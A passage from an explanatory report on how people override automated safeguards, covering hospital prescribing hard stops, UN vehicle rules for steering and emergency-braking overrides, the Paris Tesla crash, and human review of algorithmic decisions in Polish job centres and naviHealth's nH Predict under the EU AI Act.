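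The broader evidence suggests that alerts help, but it is weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. The benefit appeared in 50 of the 56 studies without randomisation but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials, which suggests that weaker study designs overstate the benefit. Only about ten studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of them found a benefit.

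### A trial of a nearly hard stop

If doctors dismiss most warnings, an obvious alternative is to block the order. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. They chose one drug combination, the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together raise the risk of bleeding. Strom told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that this was one of very few drug interactions proven to matter.

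The trial began on 9 August 2006. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the researchers randomly assigned half of 1,981 clinicians to the intervention group. The final analysis covered 1,971 of them: 1,872 resident physicians and 99 nurse practitioners. The stop displayed a window and blocked the order when a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once.

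The clinician could get past the stop by entering in the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or by leaving the ordering system and calling a pharmacist. The control group kept the hospitals' usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist called the prescriber about the combination.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug that had set off the alert within ten minutes.

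| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Reordered within ten minutes | 83 | 128 |

After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the stop (95% confidence interval 67% to 96%), but prescribers still reordered in four cases out of ten. Nearly all the reorders in both groups were for warfarin.

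The trial ended early, on 13 February 2007, because the stop had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients came to harm. The university's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because its members thought the stop was so obviously useful that it would be unethical to deny it to the control group.

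Strom thought the clinicians had probably been distracted and never called the pharmacist. Under the usual practice, the order stood unless the pharmacist persuaded the prescriber to change it, so an oversight left the patient on both drugs. Under the stop, the same oversight left the patient without a drug the doctor had wanted, which can be worse for a patient with a serious infection. David Bates, who wrote an editorial on the trial, considered the risk from delaying the best antibiotic greater than the risk from the interaction.

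At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 stops would have ended with the desired response anyway. The stop therefore changed about 85 orders and caused four known delays, or roughly one delay for every 21 changes. With only four delays, the true ratio could be anywhere from about one in 8 to one in 80. The trial's main measure was what clinicians ordered, not whether patients bled, so it can't show whether 21 fewer combined orders are worth one delay. Some of the changed orders may also have been correct originally. Penn Medicine reported in 2010 that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

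The hospitals did not keep the stop. Ordering both drugs instead prompted a call from a pharmacist.

### Later evidence on hard stops

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define a hard stop as one that either prevents an action altogether or allows it only if a third party overrides the stop. This is broader than a hard limit on an aircraft, because it includes stops that the doctor cannot override but someone else in the hospital, such as a pharmacist, can.

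Powers and colleagues concluded that hard stops are powerful but need careful implementation, with users involved in the design. TechTarget, a trade publisher, notes in its summary of the review that clinicians accepted the stops well in two of the studies, in one case probably because the stops were rare. Auto GCAS pilots gave a similar reason for trusting their system.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a specialist hospital that sorted its prescribing alerts into three levels, and shows how much the response to an alert can depend on its level.

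| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The differences are partly due to what the alerts were about, since the hospital did not assign problems to alert levels at random. A doctor who had prescribed a forbidden drug might have changed the order after only a warning. An intercepted order also does not mean that the patient did better, as the Philadelphia trial showed. Even so, the hospital's 52,146 reminders changed only 517 prescriptions, so nearly all of them took up doctors' attention with no visible benefit.

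Hospitals can also remove a choice. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* covers three studies in which hospitals took a test or other order off the screen, and laboratory testing and spending fell in all of them. Removing an option doesn't interrupt anyone, so it is an attractive hard limit for tests that patients rarely need. But a doctor with an unusual patient gets no prompt to ask for an exception.

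### Fewer alerts, or a reason for each override

The best evidence for removing low-value alerts comes from a trial in intensive care. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019), the trial's protocol, describes a stepped-wedge design, in which all units start with the old alerts and switch to the new ones at randomly chosen times. After the switch, doctors saw alerts only for highly relevant interactions. The German-language review reports that, in 9,887 patients, doctors gave 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations and monitored more of the remaining ones properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

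This trial is relevant to the question of hard stops because doctors could still override the alerts. The gain was much smaller than with the Philadelphia hard stop, but the alerts didn't block anyone's treatment. The two results aren't directly comparable, because this trial measured drugs actually given and the Philadelphia study measured reorders within ten minutes.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a similar case second-hand. One large medical centre installed a system that produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The centre replaced it with a more selective version that produced 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the alerts more often.

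Other hospitals keep the alert but require a reason for overriding it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes one such alert, for treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which made the doctor choose from a list that included "will discuss with patient" and "will review chart". Requiring a reason slightly slows the override and leaves a record for pharmacists and nurses who handle the order later, but it does not check whether the reason is true. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, one of the most common reasons was "will monitor", which describes something the doctor has yet to do. Some systems also accepted "other" with no explanation.

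Recording the reason for an override may also change who is blamed. A doctor who wrote down a sound reason is easier to defend than one who clicked the first item on the list and is now on record for a decision they barely considered. In the blame model described earlier, this increases the penalty for a wrong override and can push doctors towards accepting bad alerts. The fear of blame has some basis, since US prosecutors charged a nurse after a fatal error that followed an override of a medicine cabinet. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) finds that required reasons, graded alerts and software that learns which alerts to suppress have each proved feasible only in single-site studies.

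### When a hard limit is worth having

A hard limit prevents errors that staff would have made despite a soft alert, but it also blocks correct orders. Suppose that a share q of the orders reaching the limit are errors, and that a soft alert would already lead staff to correct a share s of those. Replacing the soft alert with a hard limit does more good than harm if blocking one correct order does less harm than

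q(1 − s) / (1 − q)

errors. The table uses an invented s of 20% and assumes that nobody finds a way round the limit.

| Share of stopped orders that are errors | A hard limit is better if blocking a correct order does less harm than |
|---|---|
| 99% | 79 errors |
| 75% | 2.4 errors |
| 25% | 0.27 of an error |
| 5% | 0.04 of an error |

The certainty of the contraindication matters most because the result changes steeply with q. Strom's example of a suitable case is prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman, which is almost never correct. Pump limits set at many times the normal dose are also good candidates. The Cincinnati sample, with 15 real discrepancies in 20, would fall in the second row of the table. Most drug interactions belong much lower, because doctors often have a reason to combine the drugs and can watch for the effects.

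The delay from a hard stop does little harm when the person it stops can fix the mistake on the spot. A nurse who has entered 2.0 instead of 0.2 can correct it in a few seconds. The Philadelphia doctors had to remember to make a telephone call, while the patient's infection or clotting risk continued. The same stop could therefore be reasonable for a drug that can wait until tomorrow but dangerous for one the patient needs today.

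Letting a second person release the stop reduces the harm from delay, but only if the request reaches that person without extra effort by the doctor. A better version of the Philadelphia stop would have held the order as pending, alerted the pharmacist automatically and raised an alarm if nobody had decided within, say, half an hour. The pharmacist also needs to know why the doctor wants the drug, and must not receive too many requests. Someone who approves dozens of harmless combinations a day will probably start approving them out of habit, just as doctors dismiss alerts.

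Pumps need a similar way around their hard limits. A nurse whose patient needs more than the hard limit can leave the drug library for basic mode, but that removes every other check as well. Letting a second nurse or a pharmacist raise that one limit for that patient would be safer, because the pump could still catch a decimal error at the higher dose.

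## How can a driver overrule steering, braking and speed assistance?

A driver usually has a second or two to override the car, whereas a nurse who hits a pump's hard limit can read the screen and enter the dose again. The driver also overrides the car with the same wheel and pedals used to drive it, so the software has to distinguish a deliberate hard press on a pedal from a startled reaction or a slip of the foot.

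Most of the rules on how drivers can override these systems come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, while the United States writes its own.

### How hard must a driver push the wheel?

A lane-keeping system uses a camera to locate the car within its lane and a motor to steer it back towards the middle. The driver and the motor act on the same steering mechanism, so the driver overrides the system by steering with more force than the motor.

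UN Regulation 79 covers steering. An older version on EUR-Lex already let drivers override assistance at any time "by deliberate action", for example to avoid an unforeseen object. The current wording, which Law Insider's *Overriding* reproduces, limits the force a driver needs to 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms. The same limit applies to emergency steering, according to UNECE. This limit is less than half the 25 pounds of force that the FAA treats as a significant override of an autopilot.

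Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses* describes a test of the force a driver needs to override steering assistance. The car follows a curve at constant speed, with a sideways acceleration of 80% to 90% of the maximum the manufacturer specifies for the system. The driver then turns the wheel until the car leaves its lane, and the car passes if this takes less than 50 newtons. The manufacturer must also document that the limit holds across the system's operating range.

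The main support for the 50-newton figure is a bench study by OICA, the international association of carmakers, and CLEPA, the parts suppliers' association. All the participants agreed that they could easily handle that force. But the industry ran the study itself, and a bench test can't show how a driver with one hand on the wheel would cope if the car suddenly steered the wrong way.

The limit is also only a maximum, so it doesn't stop manufacturers from making an override so easy that a driver who reaches for a drink overrides the system by accident.

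### What cancels automatic braking?

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision, warns the driver and then brakes. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft standard *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) contains the text of UN Regulation 152, which covers these systems in cars and vans. If the system can anticipate a collision with a car ahead early enough, it must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 13 metres in that time. The system must then command a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared.

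In good conditions, a car without passengers or luggage must avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to 42 km/h. At 60 km/h it may still hit the other car, but it must first brake to 35 km/h or less, which removes about two-thirds of its kinetic energy. These requirements assume that the driver does not interrupt the braking.

The driver must be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking. Any "positive action" that indicates the driver is aware of the emergency can count. The regulation's examples are steering, operating the direction indicator and a kick-down (flooring the accelerator). Each manufacturer gives the testing body its own list of actions, so a familiar action may not work when a driver changes cars.

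Switching the system off is designed to be harder than overriding it. If a car has an off switch, the switch must take at least two deliberate actions to use and must not work above 10 km/h. A warning light stays on while the system is off, and the system comes back on when the driver next starts the car.

The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, requires automatic braking on all new light vehicles, including braking for pedestrians. The UN regulation sets requirements for the systems manufacturers fit, but lets each country decide whether to make them compulsory. The US Department of Transportation clarified some warning and test requirements in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) but denied the other requests for changes. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, according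 to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins. In March 2026, while a legal challenge to the rule was on hold, the department told a federal appeals court that it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years.

### A press on the wrong pedal in Paris

On the evening of 11 December 2021, a taxi driver was manually driving a Tesla up the Avenue d'Ivry in Paris with three members of his family on board. The automatic braking came on suddenly, according to BEA-TT's *Paris 13th*, the English summary of an inquiry by France's land transport accident investigators. The activation was probably unneeded, because the driver had not noticed any obstacle nearby.

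The investigators think the driver mistook the automatic braking for regenerative braking, which slows an electric car when the driver eases off the accelerator. To keep the car from stopping, he pressed the accelerator hard, which cancelled the automatic braking, and the car shot forward. He panicked and kept his foot down without realising it. BEA-TT's *Rapport d’enquête technique sur l’accident d’un véhicule électrique* (2024), the full report, adds that he steered into a cycle path to avoid traffic about ten metres ahead. The car killed a cyclist at 118 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h. It then hit street furniture at 140 km/h, including a glass recycling container that burst and injured about 20 people.

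The driver's lawyer instead said that the brake had not worked and the accelerator had stuck, according to The Connexion's *Taxi driver in fatal Paris crash lodges complaint against Tesla* (2022). The investigators, who had data files from the car, named the driver's failure to understand his pedal error as the main cause. They listed his limited knowledge of the car as a contributing factor, along with the fact that pressing the accelerator could cancel the braking.

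Under Regulation 152, flooring the accelerator is an example of an action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency, but this driver did much the same thing because he did not know what the car was doing.

### Should the driver lose this override?

BEA-TT recommended that Tesla stop the accelerator from cancelling automatic braking. It also asked the DGEC, the French government directorate responsible for vehicle rules, to propose that Regulation 152 no longer give drivers the right to interrupt the braking.

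Tesla (2025) objected that drivers would then have no way to stop an unnecessary activation when another vehicle was close behind. It argued that a rear-end collision at speeds above 70 km/h could injure or kill people. It also pointed out that Regulation 152 currently requires an override.

The strength of Tesla's argument depends on the car's speed. The table shows how long a car takes to stop at 5 metres per second squared, the regulation's minimum braking demand, if nobody can cancel the braking.

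| Speed | Time to stop | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.7 s | 7 m |
| 70 km/h | 3.9 s | 38 m |
| 130 km/h | 7.2 s | 130 m |

A car following at the same speed and braking equally hard avoids a collision only if its time gap is longer than its driver's reaction time. An unneeded stop could easily be fatal on a motorway, but at the speed limit on the Avenue d'Ivry it would probably have dented a bumper.

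DGEC (2025) also rejected the recommendation, arguing that a safety system must not prevent a driver from controlling the vehicle through conscious actions. But it agreed that the Paris driver's press should not have cancelled the braking. It promised to propose more precise criteria for when a driver counts as aware, and to require that the driver be aware of the braking as well as the emergency.

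DGEC's position seems better, because removing the override might not have prevented the crash. The regulation allows the system to release the brakes once the risk of a collision has passed. If the driver's foot had still been on the accelerator then, the car could have surged forward anyway. Longer braking might have given him time to notice his mistake, but that is uncertain.

### Telling a decision from a slip

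Young and colleagues describe how pedal errors typically develop. The driver believes their foot is on the brake, so when the car speeds up they press harder, which makes it go even faster. A mistaken press can therefore be harder and longer than a deliberate one. Software can test an input in several ways, but each has a weakness.

| Test | What it filters out | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Force above a threshold | Resting hands and light bumps | A panicking driver also presses hard |
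| Minimum duration | Brief, startled movements | Delays a real override and accepts a long slip |
| Pedal released and pressed again | A foot held on the wrong pedal | Delays a real override |
| A second control, such as the indicator | Most slips | The driver may not know about it |
| A camera check that the driver is attentive | Inputs from a sleeping or distracted driver | A driver can watch the road and still press the wrong pedal |

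Requiring the driver to release the pedal and press it again looks like the most useful test for an accident like the one in Paris, because a driver who lifts their foot has already stopped pressing the wrong pedal. If the second press delays a correct override by half a second, the car travels another 4 metres at 30 km/h, or 18 metres at 130 km/h. A rule could therefore require the second press only at low speeds, where unneeded braking does the least harm and pedal errors are easiest to contain.

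Another approach is to detect the slip directly. UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 175* records that the regulation, which covers acceleration control for pedal error, came into force on 23 June 2025. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* reports that these systems detect objects in front of and behind the car and prevent sudden, unwanted acceleration, and that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal. A group is working on a global version of the rule, and GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error* (2026) lists a meeting in May 2026. These systems check the likely effect of the press, as Bainbridge recommended, so they don't need to guess what the driver meant. But a driver who has to accelerate towards an object, for example to get off a level crossing, would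 still need an override.

### Pressing through a speed limit

Intelligent speed assistance compares the car's speed with the local limit, which it reads from road signs or a digital map. A European Union (2019) regulation has required it in all new cars sold there since July 2024. The system must alert a driver who exceeds the limit, through the accelerator pedal or by other means such as a sound, but it must still let the driver go faster. Drivers can switch it off, but it must come back on the next time they start the car.

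A driver can override a soft speed limit. Young and colleagues also discuss a hard limit that physically restricts speed, and quote an estimate that it could prevent up to 37% of injury accidents. They mention an earlier objection that drivers could press through a pedal that only stiffens. But a driver who gets into trouble while overtaking may need to do that. Young and colleagues do not think a separate override switch would solve the problem, because reaching for it would take time in an emergency.

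The EU's choice avoids this danger because the driver overrides the system with the pedal they are already pressing. It also gives up part of the benefit, since the system does little to slow a driver who is speeding on purpose, so the 37% estimate does not apply to the European system.

### Blocking a lane change or resisting it

When a driver steers towards a lane that another car occupies, the software can likewise either block the steering (hard protection) or stiffen the wheel (soft protection). Drivers in the simulator experiments mentioned earlier did not fully accept being blocked, even by a computer that made no mistakes.

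Sensors make mistakes, and a driver may have a good reason to swerve. If a child runs into the road, clipping the car in the next lane may be the least bad option, but a system that checks only that lane would keep the car heading toward the child.

The formula for hard limits in hospitals gives a rough idea of when blocking a lane change is worthwhile. Suppose that 95% of the lane changes that trigger the protection are mistakes, and that drivers abandon 60% of those mistakes when the wheel stiffens. In every 100 activations, hard protection prevents 38 more collisions than soft protection, but also blocks 5 justified manoeuvres. Hard protection is better if blocking one justified manoeuvre does less harm than 7.6 of the collisions it prevents. If only 60% are mistakes and drivers abandon 80% of those, the threshold falls to 0.3 collisions, and soft protection is almost certainly better.

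These figures are invented, and the real ones probably vary with the type of road. On a motorway, most drivers who steer towards a car in their blind spot haven't seen it, and a stiffer wheel may be enough to make them look. In a town, drivers have more reasons to swerve. The answer also depends on the sensors, because a false detection makes the software block a harmless lane change.

### Sharing the wheel

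With lane keeping and soft protection, the driver and the motor push on the wheel at the same time. If the motor does this continuously, so the driver can always feel which way the software is steering, researchers call it haptic shared control. Control authority then shifts gradually, depending on which of them pushes harder, without a button press or handover.

Suppose the motor's force grows in proportion to the car's distance from the middle of the lane. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide reaches the line when it is 0.85 metres off-centre. If crossing the line must take no more than 50 newtons, the force can rise by at most about 59 newtons per metre. A driver who moves over half a metre to give a cyclist more room then has to resist about 29 newtons until the car has passed. A weaker motor would be less tiring to resist but would do less for a driver who is drifting out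 of the lane.

The designer must also decide whether the force should grow with time. Many controllers add up a small, persistent error and push harder the longer it lasts, which helps in a steady crosswind. But if the driver is causing the error on purpose, the controller keeps adding force against them, and the car may lurch when they let go. Similarly, the autopilot at Nagoya kept trimming against the first officer's push. One remedy is to stop adding up the error while the driver is pushing.

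A guiding force that lets drivers feel what the software is about to do does not guarantee better driving. Drivers who get used to the force could do worse on a road where the system can't find the lane markings, as the Delft pilots did when they lost theirs.

### When the car is in charge

The driver remains responsible for the driving throughout with the systems described so far, and also under UN Regulation 171, which covers assistance that steers and controls speed together. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car without the driver's supervision until they signal the driver to take over. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) describes the activated system as "in primary control of the vehicle".

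A driver who isn't supervising has less basis for a decision, so the car should treat their input differently. Under Regulation 157, a steering input overrides the system only if it exceeds a threshold of force and duration, which manufacturers must set to prevent unintentional overrides. The threshold also depends on whether the driver appears attentive. If the system detects that an input is about to cause a collision, it may reduce or suppress the input. The regulation therefore permits a hard limit when the driver is most likely to be wrong, although the driver may also have seen something that the sensors missed.

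When the system asks the driver to take over, the car must switch off any films or other activities on its own displays, according to UNECE. This removes one distraction, but the driver still has to work out what is happening on the road. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, call the distinction between supervised and unsupervised automation "highly tenuous". They ask how someone who has not been watching the road is supposed to know what to do. They cite an experiment in which the automation failed just before a curve and the participants, though free to steer, could not do so in time to keep the vehicle on the road.

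### After an override

Once the driver stops pushing, the function can resume, stay off, or wait until the driver turns it on again. The rules differ.

| Function | After the driver overrides it | After the driver switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | May stay on standby, as long as the driver has priority during the override | Depends on the type of system |
| Emergency braking | That braking ends, but the function stays on | Off until the next start |
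| Speed assistance | Stays on | Off until the next start |

Standby suits a driver who steers round a parked car and wants the help back afterwards. It suits a driver who grabs the wheel to correct the system's mistake less well, because the system may resume and repeat it. UNECE's *UN R79* (2021) proposed clarifying the standby wording, and the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the clarification.

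The system can also stop steering on its own, for example when it no longer detects the lane markings. Carsten and Martens found that in the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a steering wheel symbol then changed from green to grey. Without a sound, a driver watching the road might notice only when the car began to drift. Some cars gave an audible warning, but only if the driver was not holding the wheel. Manufacturers may have improved these displays since 2018.

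A silent dropout is more dangerous than an override because the driver doesn't know that they need to steer. It also makes later overrides harder to interpret. A driver who isn't sure whether the system is on may push the wheel just to find out, and the software could treat the push as an attempt to override it.

Automatic braking comes back on at each start, which limits how long a driver can keep it off. On *Tangmere*, by contrast, crews could leave the valve open for a whole journey, and nothing closed it automatically afterwards. A driver who dislikes automatic braking can still repeat the two steps on every trip. The introduction to Regulation 152 says false warnings and false braking should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off.

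It is hard to tell how common this is. France told a UNECE working party in September 2025 that its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports about automatic braking, according to UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025). People who complain are not a representative sample, and the reports don't show how many drivers then switched the system off. OICA replied that pressing the accelerator was one way to suppress unwanted braking and questioned whether the regulation was the main cause of a crash at 140 km/h in a city.

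The working party met to share data in January 2026. Later that month Germany and Japan proposed an informal group to revise Regulation 152, and the working party approved it, according to UNECE's *AEBS* (2026). To set better thresholds, the group would need to know how often drivers cancel the braking, how many of those cancellations are mistakes, and how many drivers switch the system off after an unneeded activation. France has also asked for cars to record more data. Regulators currently require some data for only the last five seconds before a crash, while BEA-TT recommended 30 seconds. A longer record would show more clearly whether a driver meant to override the car.

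## Can people overrule AI decision systems in practice?

AI decision systems sort people, score them or predict something about them, such as how long a patient will need care. Most are formally advisory, and a member of staff makes the decision. Staff who disagree with a recommendation usually only have to pick another option on a screen, whereas a driver who disagrees with the car has to push against a motor. Woods suspected in 1985 that the right to reject such advice might mean little. Governments and insurers have since used these systems on very large numbers of people, and two cases show fairly clearly how much that right meant in practice.

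### Poland's profiles for the unemployed

In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, the software used 24 pieces of data. Eight of these, such as age, gender and disability, came from registration. The rest came from an interview in which the clerk matched the person's answers to a fixed list. About two-thirds of people were placed in the second profile, which gave access to the most help. Around 30% were placed in the third, for people with serious difficulties, and job centres offered them little.

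The clerk could accept or refuse the result. Early statistics showed that clerks changed it in just under 1% of cases, and later research put the rate below 4%. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The software prompted clerks for a justification only when they departed from its result. In the blame model described earlier, this raises the threshold for overriding, because the person who disagrees takes on both the extra work and the risk.

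*Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that counsellors had little time for each unemployed person, with an average caseload of 234 in 2014. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. The unemployed person could not see which answers the clerk had ticked or appeal against the profile.

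Clerks who rarely override a system may be right to defer to it, as the cheese factory operator was in complying with every alert, but there was little reason to trust the Polish scores as much. The labour ministry had adjusted the formula to split people into the three groups in set proportions, at first 20%, 60% and 20%, without analysing what help they needed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, so many offices were accepting nearly all the results of a tool they thought little of.

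Clerks also influenced profiles in less visible ways. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whose real problem was having no address. Another approach was to ensure that homeless people got the third profile whatever their score. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, adds that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the person wanted, while many treated the computer as the decision-maker.

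The official override rate misses most of this. Douer and Meyer's measure of causal share would also miss it, because it would count the ticked answers as something the machine had sensed. Choosing the answers, which resembles the covert work system at the nuclear plant, gave clerks some practical power but left no record that they disagreed. It could also harm the unemployed person as easily as help them.

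People outside the job centres eventually stopped the system. The Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system used. The government agreed to scrap it by December 2019.

### A 1% target at naviHealth

In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, which provide public health insurance mainly for older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth managed patients' care after hospital stays for several insurers, using an algorithm called nH Predict. The algorithm compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

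The health news site STAT obtained internal documents on how staff had to use the algorithm's estimate of nursing-home stays. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, managers told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the projected days, and in 2023 narrowed this to 1%. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the entry for STAT's series, says that employees could be fired if they did not comply. Some employees argued that particular patients needed longer stays, but Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports that the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm.

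STAT reporters Ross and Herman describe a patient whose predicted stay was 16.6 days. Two days before she was denied payment, a naviHealth medical director cited this estimate when asserting that she no longer qualified for cover. One percent of the predicted stay is about four hours.

The company described the 1% margin as an overall target, so one patient could presumably stay longer if others left sooner. If a case manager has 20 patients with the same prediction and their predicted stays total 332 days, the margin is 3.3 days. One patient who needs another week uses more than twice that, so the manager can meet the target only by ending other patients' stays early. Although the software does not block anything, the target is close to a hard limit in practice.

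A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that nH Predict is not used to make coverage decisions, and the company repeatedly told STAT that it was only a guide. This could be formally true if a physician approved each denial, but the target could still have left that physician with little practical authority. The evidence for the target comes from leaked documents and employees' accounts, which no court has yet weighed.

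Appeal outcomes are weaker evidence against the algorithm than they look. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth claims that patients who appealed these denials won over 90% of the time, and people often quote this as a 90% error rate. According to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For every 100,000 denials, that means about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with nothing known about the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered also cites a federal review in which about 95% of appealed nursing-home denials ended in approval, compared with 97% for requests naviHealth had processed. The small gap suggests the problem is not specific to this algorithm. The appeals do show that reviewers not working to the target often disagreed with the original decision.

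### Where the lawsuit stands

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group in November 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. In February 2025 a judge let part of the case continue, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the remaining claims rest on the plan's terms, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

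UnitedHealth asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota to consider first whether the company had used the nH Predict algorithm "in place of physician medical directors" for the named patients, according to the court's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). That wording favours the company, because a physician who signs whatever the algorithm suggests has not literally been replaced. The court refused to split the case. In March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in six of seven disputed categories, at least in part, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

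As of August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about the company's late attempt to change its defences (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026), and the court had not decided whether the algorithm replaced the physicians' judgement. If the court reaches that question, the internal documents about targets should matter more than the job titles of the people who signed the denials.

### How many errors can a rare override catch?

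Neither case includes a record of whether individual overrides were right, but the override rate still limits how many errors they could have corrected. If the machine is wrong in a share e of cases and staff override a share r, they can correct at most r/e of the errors, even if every override is justified.

| Share of results that are wrong (invented) | Most errors caught at a 1% override rate | Most errors caught at a 4% override rate |
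|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 25% | 4% | 16% |

An agency could check whether its human review works by having someone examine a random sample of the results staff accepted. If 10% of those are wrong and staff change only 1% of all results, the review provides little protection.

Douer and Meyer's students, by contrast, overrode a strong classifier too often. They had no supervisor to fear, no queue of people waiting and no form to fill in when they disagreed. Their task was also much simpler than judging a stranger's job prospects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that deference in offices comes at least partly from working conditions. *How Context Matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, is consistent with this. It notes that earlier research had concentrated on people's cognitive limits, and finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and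 technology shaped the clerks' oversight.

If reviewers accept the software's recommendations because agreeing is easier, some fixes are fairly cheap. An agency could require a short reason for a random sample of acceptances as well as for every override, so that agreeing isn't always easier. It could also stop judging reviewers by how often they agree with the software. Giving them more time per case would probably help most, but it costs more, and agencies often buy the software to save time.

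### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation could try to avoid the limit by putting a person at the end of the process. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes official guidance that the oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture", but adds that nobody has yet fully defined what makes it meaningful. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) describes the human mediator as someone with the competence and authority to change the output.

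The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets human oversight requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment, public benefits and policing. Article 14 mainly concerns the companies that build these systems. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

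Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. In this report's terms, these people must have the ability and authority to use the means of override that Article 14 requires.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

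The Act might not have changed much in Poland. Officials wrote the scoring rules by hand, and the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules set by people, so the profiling tool might have fallen outside it. A target like naviHealth's would be easier to challenge, because it is hard to argue that someone who could lose their job for disagreeing has the authority that Article 26 requires. But the article does not mention targets or caseloads, so regulators and courts will have to settle what "authority" and "support" cover. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) adds some of the missing detail, calling for training and support, explainable decisions, a clear interface, and operators with the necessary expertise and "fitting intentions".

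### Does a human overseer make a flawed system acceptable?

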